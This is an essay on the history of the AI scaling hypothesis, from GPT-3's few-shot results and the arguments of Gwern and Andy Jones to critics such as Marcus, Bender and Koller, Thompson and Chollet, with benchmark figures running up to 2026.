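Such laws are still hard to fit reliably. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training set-up and fitting method can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check them. No accepted theory yet settles which choices are right. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism.

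Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a smaller model is cheaper to run. A company that expects heavy use can therefore save money by training a small model on many more tokens than the ratio suggests. By the figures in *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-3, from 2024, was trained on about 1,875.

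## GPT-3 and the argument for the scaling hypothesis, 2020

The scaling laws let OpenAI predict a language model's loss before training it. Some people at OpenAI had believed for years that more compute would do far more than lower the loss. GPT-3, published in May 2020, led others to argue this openly.

### The idea before GPT-3

Amodei came to the scaling hypothesis through speech recognition. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that when he joined Baidu in late 2014, everyone said the field lacked the algorithms it needed. He had plenty of data and GPUs, and his one task was to build the best speech recogniser he could. He tried more layers, longer training and more data, and saw very consistent patterns. At first he assumed these were specific to speech. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that he then saw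 the same patterns in other tasks between 2014 and 2017, including Dota and robotics.

Ilya Sutskever held the same view. Shortly before OpenAI started, he told Amodei that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei understood him to mean that a network will improve if researchers give it good data and enough room, and avoid numerical mistakes. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas behind large neural networks all already existed, but the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

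Amodei wrote his version down in an unpublished document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Patel in early 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He claimed that clever new techniques matter very little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale (such as predicting text or winning a game), and two things that keep the calculation numerically stable. The hypothesis covered robotics and game-playing as well as language.

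The date of Amodei's document is slightly uncertain. He said 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, does not treat his account as a story rewritten with hindsight, but outsiders cannot check the document. Amodei also wasn't certain at the time. He told a16z, an investment firm, that GPT-2 gave him confidence in 2019, and he told Patel that even in 2019 he put the odds at about 50/50.

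Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", in March 2019. He argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods which can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Amodei considers this basically the same hypothesis as his own. Sutton's claim is weaker in one respect, because he does not specify which general method leads to intelligence. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, described him as unconvinced by language models. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Someone can therefore accept the bitter lesson and still think that laboratories are scaling the wrong method.

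### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They called the largest one GPT-3. Its design was almost the same as that of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives its training compute:

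6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP ≈ 3,650 petaflop/s-days

This agrees with the published 3,640, about twice AlphaGo Zero's.

Until then, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually fine-tuned it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues did not change GPT-3's parameters. They put examples of the task in the prompt (the text that the model continues), followed by an unfinished example for it to complete. They called this few-shot learning when the prompt held several examples (typically 10 to 100), one-shot with a single example, and zero-shot with only an instruction.

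| Test | Zero-shot (%) | One-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) | Best other system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

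GPT-3's win on TriviaQA is impressive because the best competing system there, as on the other two question-answering tests, was fine-tuned and could also look up documents. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 was still far below the human score of 95.6%. It also did poorly on some reading tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The results by model size mattered more for the scaling hypothesis. On LAMBADA, examples with a blank at the end can show a language model that exactly one word should follow, which it otherwise has no way of knowing. Those examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points but raised GPT-3's by 10. With examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version beat Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Across 42 tests, average few-shot scores rose faster with model size than average zero-shot scores, although Brown and colleagues warned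 against treating the average as a rigorous measure.

GPT-3 scored 8.2 points higher than Turing-NLG on LAMBADA without being given any examples. It was about ten times as large, or 3.4 doublings, so it gained 2.4 points per doubling. An earlier doubling in the size of the best models had gained only 1.5 points, which led some researchers to conclude that scaling was running out. GPT-3's result showed that the gains had not shrunk, although the comparison is rough because the two models differed in more than size.

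GPT-3's loss also stayed close to the power law that OpenAI had fitted to smaller models, as compute increased another hundredfold.

Brown and colleagues tried to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They later checked the overlap and found that it had little effect on most scores. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. People who saw few-shot learning as a step towards general intelligence had in mind a model that learns new tasks.

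Specialists whose discussions are summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) also found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected performance to keep improving with much larger models.

### Gwern's argument

Gwern, an independent writer, had expected the scaling curves to bend before models reached 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 changed his mind. His case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* is long and full of asides, but it has roughly four steps:

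1. Laboratories can train models with far more compute than GPT-3, and some will.
2. The loss will keep falling as they do.
3. A model can predict text as well as people do only if it can reason and understands what the text describes.
4. A large enough network, trained on enough varied data, will therefore become generally intelligent.

Gwern estimated that GPT-3's compute cost about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million. That was a lot for a machine-learning project but very little for a large company or a government. He therefore expected training compute to increase by another 100 to 1,000 times, though he was unsure whether anyone would pay for it. Nearly five months after GPT-3, no other laboratory had published a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG, and he thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race.

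The curve fitted to GPT-3's results predicts that a thousand times as much compute would reduce the loss by a further 30%. Gwern argued that if halving the loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3 had brought so many new abilities, this further reduction might bring many more.

The halving of the loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is almost certainly a mistake. Gwern got GPT-2's loss of 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of 10, which gives bits, whereas the GPT-3 formula gives nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, the same value that OpenAI's 2020 law gives for a model of its size. The loss therefore fell from 2.30 to 1.73, or about 25%. This correction does not weaken Gwern's argument and may strengthen it, because a thousandfold increase in compute would then reduce the loss by slightly more than the change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

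A more serious difficulty in 2020 was that Gwern's extrapolation ran well past 10^4 petaflop/s-days, where OpenAI's scaling laws made contradictory predictions. Chinchilla removed most of the contradiction two years later. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that the loss curves were starting to bend, while practical performance kept improving at about the same rate.

**From prediction to reasoning.** Gwern first argues that the errors people find most obvious add little to a model's loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that picks "he" or "she" at random incurs a loss of 1 bit, or 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Subtler mistakes, such as describing someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, add much less because they are rare.

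As a model improves, then, it runs out of easy things to learn, such as spelling and common phrases, and is left with logic, physical common sense and people's intentions. Gwern put human performance at roughly 0.7 bits per character and thought models were still more than 0.4 bits worse. If a model predicted every possible text as well as a person could, including dialogues and mathematics lessons, he saw no sense in which it would fail to understand them.

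He also gave the objections to this argument, which he had found "logically impeccable" but never convincing, because it felt like a magic trick. Theorists know of algorithms that would solve AI in principle but would need a computer larger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists, or models vastly larger than anyone could build. The network design might be unable to represent abstractions at all. Or a model might keep absorbing facts forever, each lowering the loss a little, and never learn to reason.

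The last of these objections points to a gap in the argument. Gwern's conclusion holds for a model that matches people on every text, but the scaling laws predict only the average loss. A model could reach the human average by knowing far more facts than any person while reasoning worse. Amodei told Patel that scaling might fail for a similar reason, though he did not expect this to happen. The words that matter most for a skill such as advanced programming may be so rare that training concentrates on everything else.

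Gwern set his doubts aside because GPT-3 could learn tasks from examples, although nobody had designed it to. He suggested that a large network contains many possible solutions, and that the ones that memorise are the quickest to learn. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so memorising works better at first. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough data the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them. He thought that learning from examples might arise in the same way, once a model had seen enough varied tasks.

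This is plausible, but Gwern presented it as a guess. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear at GPT-3's size, and he said he didn't know what a lower loss would bring. Amodei likewise told Patel that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that he could not have said when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. A model's success at addition can rise suddenly even though the probability it assigns to the right answer may have been climbing for a long time, from one in a million to one in a thousand.

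GPT-3 is good evidence that scale produces some general abilities that nobody planned, but weaker evidence that it will produce all the others. Gwern described text prediction as a big part of what was needed, but did not expect it to be enough on its own. He imagined future systems that combined a large model of text, images and video with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks.

### How long a million-fold increase would take

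In a footnote, Gwern estimated how much compute it would take to predict text as well as a person. He guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a human's. Under the formula, halving that loss to 0.86 would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute.

The time this takes depends on how fast compute grows. At 11.5-fold a year, the trend OpenAI reported in 2018, a million-fold increase takes:

log(1,000,000) / log(11.5) ≈ 5.7 years

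At 5-fold a year, slightly faster than the average that Sevilla and colleagues later found for 2010 to 2022, it takes 8.6 years.

| Increase over GPT-3 | At 11.5-fold a year | At 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 years (early 2023) | 4.3 years (late 2024) |
| 1,000,000-fold | 5.7 years (early 2026) | 8.6 years (end of 2028) |
| 2,200,000-fold | 6.0 years (mid-2026) | 9.1 years (mid-2029) |

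Gwern rounded up and got 6.3 years, or 2027. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and wrote that results like this were a good reason to think the compute trend would soon break. At 2020 prices, the training run would cost about $10 trillion. If the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, as in Hernandez and Brown's efficiency measurements, the run would cost about $1 billion by 2038. His 2027 and 2038 dates use the same compute estimate and differ only in how much someone is willing to spend.

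The human benchmark is the weakest part of the calculation. Gwern found no human scores for that text, so he relied largely on LAMBADA, for which OpenAI had claimed a human score without a source. If the human loss is 1.0 instead of 0.86, the formula requires about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute, and if it is 0.75, about 38 million times. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year, reaching those levels takes 4.7 and 7.1 years. As with Moravec's estimates of the brain, a large error in the target changes the date relatively little, but here the cost differs by a factor of 400.

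### The strong and weak hypotheses

Gwern defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the claim that, once researchers have a network design that scales, they can get more sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger and larger versions of it. On this view, the behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on many varied tasks. He compared this to the human brain, which looks much like an enlarged primate brain. He thought that Sutskever, Amodei and others at OpenAI believed the hypothesis and had bet the organisation on it.

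Gwern ascribed a weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind. On this view, AGI needs the right algorithms for each of the brain's functions, such as long-term memory or exploration, and researchers must invent these one at a time. Compute matters because the module for each function will be very large and because, as Shane Legg had written in 2009, it helps researchers find algorithms. Once researchers had a system as capable as a rat, a human-level system would mostly be a larger version of it. Gwern guessed that this approach would take another decade or two.

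The weak and strong scaling hypotheses imply different amounts of warning before AGI. If the weak hypothesis is true, AGI arrives after a series of separate inventions that outsiders can watch. Under the strong hypothesis, the main thing missing in 2020 was the decision to spend money, which a company could make at any time. AGI developed this way would be close to Christiano's "prosaic" AGI, which is built from known methods.

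Gwern was an outsider who inferred his account of DeepMind from its publications and its leaders' remarks, and he said he was unsure of Legg's views at the time. The account was soon out of date, as DeepMind went on to train Gopher, and by 2022 Gwern was writing that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scaling a priority.

### Jones's overhang argument

In July 2020 the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones argued that the money might come very soon. He feared that GPT-3 had provided the algorithm needed to exploit the hardware overhang that had worried forum readers in 2019, and that companies could already build a far more capable system but had not realised they could.

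He thought that GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious, immediate and transformative economic value. Its compute cost an estimated $5 million, and he guessed that staff cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from the market. Given those sums, he thought that spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger was entirely plausible.

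He then estimated the price of compute. A V100, the type of chip that OpenAI had used, cost about $10,000 and ran at 30 × 10^12 FLOP/s by his conservative figure. A petaflop/s takes 33 of them, and if they last only a year:

33 × $10,000 / 365 ≈ $900 per petaflop/s-day

Jones rounded this to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. For a lower limit, he used a $1,000 gaming card with a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which gives about $25 per petaflop/s-day. A run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would take 364,000 petaflop/s-days and cost between $9 million and $360 million, which, on his figures, the companies could easily afford.

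The lower limit is too optimistic because it leaves out electricity and networking and assumes that the chips run at full speed. Jones suspected it was too low, since otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 sooner. Connecting the chips was also an obstacle. Finishing such a run in 100 days would take about 120,000 V100s working on one model, and one commenter pointed out that linking hundreds of thousands of chips is a very different problem from linking 500.

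He expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months. He was more tentative about what would follow. If a model 1,000 times larger clearly outperformed people at a wide range of paid work, investment might rise towards $1 trillion. If it didn't, he expected progress to slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvements.

Gwern also worried that whoever has the hardware to train a human-level model could immediately run thousands of copies of it, because training a network costs millions of times as much as running it once. GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, but generating 100 pages of output used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. For safety researchers, the ability to run so many copies matters more than the training cost, because the world would go from having no such systems to having very many.

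The hundredfold projects did not come, and when a reader pointed this out nine months later, Jones called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months of the post, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely in that time. Even Gopher used less than twice GPT-3's compute.

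Jones was right that companies could afford much larger models, but the people in charge of the budgets proved much harder to persuade than he had expected. He had assumed that others would react to GPT-3 roughly as he had, but he knew of nobody else who had dropped everything because of it to work on AI safety. He said he was "not unhappy" about the delay. Gwern's explanation was that GPT-3 had used up only the overhang in ordinary industrial research budgets, and that going further required executives who really believed in scaling.

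### Gwern's reassessment in 2022

Gwern returned to his argument in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022). He recalled that many researchers had first dismissed GPT-3 as a waste of compute for moderate gains. Two years later, several organisations had built their own versions, and critics complained that better results from larger models were too obvious to be interesting. He judged that the hypothesis had held up and the curves had not bent. His evidence was mostly new systems, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, play games and control a robot arm.

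He did change his mind about model size, but not about the compute part of the hypothesis. In 2020 he had looked forward to models with trillions of parameters. After Chinchilla, he predicted that the size of dense networks, which use every parameter for every prediction, would peak with PaLM, and that laboratories would put their compute into training models of that size properly.

He also made predictions for the next two years and later added notes on how they had turned out:

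| Prediction in May 2022 | Gwern's later note |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong, and his most important mistake |
| Somebody will get round to generating music | The companies Suno and Udio did |
| Deep learning will take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true |
| The largest image models will stop falling for pictures altered to fool them | Not proven, and researchers dropped the subject |
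| Models will be able to keep learning after their initial training | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |

In reviewing his own work, Gwern was fairly forgiving about the first item. He wrote that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's popularity, or that it would panic the large companies into releasing their own models. Neither he nor Jones had a curve to extrapolate for how companies would behave. Jones had expected them to react to GPT-3 within months, but they held back. Gwern expected that to continue, but the companies were racing within a year.

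He listed several things that could still stop scaling. Most deep learning researchers had no interest in it, and some were hostile, so a few departures or appointments could end a programme. Investors might also withdraw. He thought laboratories could make up for such delays later, because hardware would keep improving in the meantime and build up a new overhang. He worried more about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which might destroy the factories that make most advanced chips and set back progress for years. In that case, he wrote, forecasts of AGI by 2029 could be dismissed.

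## Researchers who rejected the extrapolation

Gwern and Jones thought that a company willing to pay for a much larger GPT-3 would get a much more capable system. Many researchers disagreed. Some thought the money would run out, as Carey had in 2018, and others thought that language models lacked something no amount of compute would supply. Their objections often mixed testable predictions about what larger systems would fail to do with claims about what deserves to be called understanding or intelligence, which test scores alone can't settle.

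### The cost of further progress

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, told a conference in July 2019 that it was "just not possible" to sustain the growth OpenAI had reported, which he put at tenfold a year. He expected more compute to keep bringing gains, but more slowly, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019). As an example of how little compute a good method can need, the same article reports that training Pluribus, a poker program, cost $150 in cloud computing.

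Pesenti was more specific that December in an interview with Will Knight, *Is AI Development About to Hit Wall* (2019). He said that a top experiment then cost seven figures and would never cost nine or ten, because nobody could afford it. Training compute did grow more slowly than tenfold a year, at about fourfold by Sevilla and colleagues' estimate. But Pesenti was wrong about what companies could afford, since Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of 2022, Pesenti was excited by the progress of language models but still sceptical of the term AGI, according to Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*.

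In July 2020, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, tried to measure how fast the costs would rise. They began with theory. Deep learning tends to work best when a network has more parameters than training examples. NoisyStudent, a leading image-recognition system at the time, had 480 million parameters for 1.2 million images. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, so if the parameters have to grow in step with the number of examples, n, compute grows at least as n². Statistical theory also implies that the error typically falls no faster than 1/√n. Putting these together:

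compute ∝ n² and error ∝ 1/√n, so compute ∝ (1/error)^4

Halving the error therefore takes at least 16 times the compute. The researchers saw this as the tradeoff for flexibility. They simulated a problem in which only 10 of 1,000 possible factors mattered. A model given only those 10 factors needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model given all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, reduced the 1,500 observations to 175 but saved much less computation.

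They then collected 1,058 papers on image recognition, object detection, translation and two other language tasks. On ImageNet, compute had grown as roughly the ninth power of 1/error, with a 95% range from 7 to 13.9, so halving the error had taken about 500 times the compute. That estimate used the number of operations in one pass through the network. A cruder measure, which multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time, gave an exponent of about 14. Here are some of their projections, using 2020 hardware and two curves that fitted the data about equally well:

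| Task | Error in 2020 | Target | Extra compute (power law) | Cost (power law) | Cost (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | 11.5% | 5% | 10^5 times | $10^11 | $10^19 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 4.6% | 2% | 10^2 times | $10^7 | $10^15 |
| Detecting objects in pictures | 46.7% | 30% | 10^9 times | $10^15 | $10^21 |
| Translating English to French | 54.4% | 30% | 10^11 times | $10^15 | $10^22 |

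Thompson and colleagues presented these sums as a measure of how much more efficient the field would have to become, and did not expect anyone to spend them. They concluded that researchers would have to improve deep learning dramatically or move to other methods.

The dollar figures are sensitive to the exponent. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% reduces it by a factor of 2.3, which takes about 1,800 times as much compute with an exponent of 9 (2.3^9) and about 116,000 times as much with an exponent of 14 (2.3^14). The ImageNet projection evidently uses the steeper estimate. If the ninth-power relation held for training costs, the projected cost would be about $2 billion, not $100 billion. The data also come from published systems that differed in many ways besides compute, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. The researchers also estimated that three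 years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 15 years of better algorithms would have the same effect as the required 10^5-fold increase, although the researchers warned that the estimate might not hold for the most advanced systems.

Their argument also depends on error on a fixed test being a good measure of how valuable progress is. OpenAI's scaling laws imply that reducing a language model's loss by a given factor requires multiplying training compute by about the twentieth power of that factor, a much steeper relation than ImageNet's. Yet GPT-3 could do many things that GPT-2 could not, with only a modestly lower loss. Thompson and colleagues were right that each reduction in error is very expensive, but they underestimated how much companies would pay for it.

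### Marcus's test prompts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, objected for a different reason. He thought language models did not understand what they were writing about. In January 2020 he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine. He treated GPT-2 as a test of whether a mind can learn almost everything from experience, as the philosopher John Locke held, or needs built-in knowledge of things like objects, time and cause. GPT-2 had almost no built-in knowledge and had trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

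Marcus praised GPT-2's fluency, its ability to stay on topic and its tolerance of typing errors. But when he described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, it gave the total as five. When he described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. It gave Italian as the language of someone who grew up in Rome, but Creole for Mykonos and English for Hamburg. It scored about 20.6% on a small benchmark he had presented the month before.

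Marcus was also answering Sutskever, who had told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted. That is true, but it shows only that understanding does not require perfect prediction, and Sutskever had claimed that perfect prediction would be enough. A perfect predictor would have to count the trophies in Marcus's example correctly, so his examples are better evidence that GPT-2 was far from predicting perfectly than that Sutskever was wrong.

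Gary Marcus concluded that it was time to invest in other approaches. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols, stored knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

GPT-3 came out four months later, and readers who gave it Marcus's old prompts reported that it handled them well. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote new ones. OpenAI refused to give them access, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran 157 tests for them in August 2020. He ran most prompts twice, once with GPT-3 always choosing the most probable next token and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published every result, including these:

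| Situation in the prompt | Most probable continuation | Continuation with some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| You drink cranberry juice with a teaspoon of bleach in it | You are in hospital (success) | It tastes OK (flawed) |
| You drink cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | You are dead (failure) | You stop because of the look on your brother's face (failure) |
| At your birth, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo | You were born in Barcelona (success) | You were born in Tokyo (failure) |
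| Your dining table is too wide for the doorway | You saw the door in half (failure) | You have to take the table apart (success) |

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in their tests of GPT-3, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. The failures therefore show that GPT-3 could make bad mistakes on simple matters, but not how often it did. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their *MIT Technology Review* article about the tests, they blamed the small sample on OpenAI's secrecy and said they had found major problems in every kind of reasoning they tested.

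The tests also left it unclear what GPT-3 was getting wrong. It had learned to continue text, and stories that dwell on someone drinking a strange mixture often end badly. The poisoning might have been a mistake about grape juice or a reasonable prediction of how that kind of story ends.

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander described what he saw as a recurring cycle: critics list simple tasks that a model fails, a larger model does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given example right. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away, as *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes him.

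The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid all such blunders. Even if they did, he argued, it would not show that human language works as GPT-3 does, or that the models were approaching AGI. His point about human language is a claim about people, so better model scores cannot refute it. He also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles except as a demonstration, but the spread of ChatGPT soon made that out of date.

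Marcus's examples have done badly as predictions, since current models handle prompts like these easily. His broader claim that something is missing is harder to check, because he has not named a task that a system without the missing part could never do. He has not given up the claim, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). He can fairly point out that current systems are more than larger versions of GPT-3. Many run programs and look things up, which brings them somewhat closer to the hybrid he proposed.

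### Bender and Koller's octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further than Marcus. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however large it is. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began on Twitter in 2018, and their paper won an award at its conference.

They distinguished form from meaning. Form is the part of language that anyone can observe, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

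M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a set of pairs, each joining an expression to a communicative intent, or purpose for speaking, that it can convey. Understanding an expression, in their account, means working out the intent behind it. A language model's training data contain only expressions, and they argued that these give too little information to reconstruct the pairs.

To illustrate this, Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable and learns to predict the replies, without ever seeing anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker, A, describes a catapult for coconuts, it can only repeat praise that has followed similar messages. A accepts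 the reply because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what a bear or a stick is. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

They made the same argument about a model trained on all the Java programs on a large website, with no data on what any program does when it runs.

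An obvious reply is that the octopus had too little to read. It had only two people's conversation, whereas GPT-3's training text included descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons by a huge number of writers. A person can learn a lot about a country from books without visiting it. Bender and Koller could answer that such a reader already knows what most of the words refer to. They cited the philosopher Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone.

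This part of the disagreement is about what "meaning" means, and larger models will not resolve it. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Their own example is no longer such a test, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The general prediction is nearly impossible to check, because they did not specify how sensitive the test has to be and few leading systems still learn only from text. Developers also train them on pictures, people's ratings of their answers, and the results of running code, the information missing from the Java example.

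Bender and Koller accepted that language models might become important parts of a system that does understand language. Their argument is therefore compatible with very capable AI and has little bearing on timelines. A program that could break into a power grid would be just as dangerous if it did not understand language in their sense.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence and the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the way the field measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's Dota program, for example, owed its skill to a vast number of practice games. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

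intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the information a system has about a task before it starts, and experience is the data it receives while learning. The numerator is larger when the final test differs more from anything the system was trained on. On this definition, a system that needs a million examples to learn a game is less intelligent than one that reaches the same level with ten, if both started with the same priors.

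Chollet has summed this up by calling intelligence a process and skill its output. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on his work, praises the definition but expresses doubt that it captures everything people mean by the word. That doubt is reasonable, because the definition cannot be true or false as a prediction can, and a very skilled but inefficient system could still do most jobs.

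He also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old ones should not help much.

For several years, enlarging language models hardly improved their scores. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, a 2024 model trained with far more compute, scored 5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering, so the jump did not come from pretraining alone, the initial training on text that the 2020 scaling laws describe.

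The first version, ARC-AGI-1, is now nearly solved. ARC Prize has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles, designed to resist systems that had beaten the first version by using more compute. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of its private puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to what the largest laboratories can do, because the competition strictly limits how much compute entrants may use.

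ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores a system by how many actions it takes to solve a game it has never seen, compared with people. To beat the test, a system must on average need no more actions than people do. The best score has risen very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
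| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, set-up with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other systems, as it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The gap between the two September scores shows how much the software around a model can matter.

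These scores are evidence against the view that systems built on language models would never handle unfamiliar problems, which some people thought ARC had proved. They do not show that pretraining on more text would be enough, because the leading systems also rely on reinforcement learning and long reasoning at run time. Nor do they show that the systems learn efficiently in Chollet's original sense. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a model can compute for any length of time between moves, and the score does not reflect how much data was used to train it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in cost.

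Chollet's organisation still defines intelligence as efficiency, and when it published the September scores it said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. That is consistent with what he wrote in 2019, but it makes the test less decisive than it once seemed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle more than general intelligence. If a near-perfect score would not show general intelligence, GPT-3's near-zero score was also weaker evidence that it was far from it.

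### Doubters who took AI risk seriously

Some people who worried about advanced AI also rejected the extrapolation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that computing power was not the bottleneck, because a faster computer running the wrong algorithm only produces the wrong answer sooner. He thought human-level AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs, including in language understanding and long-term planning.

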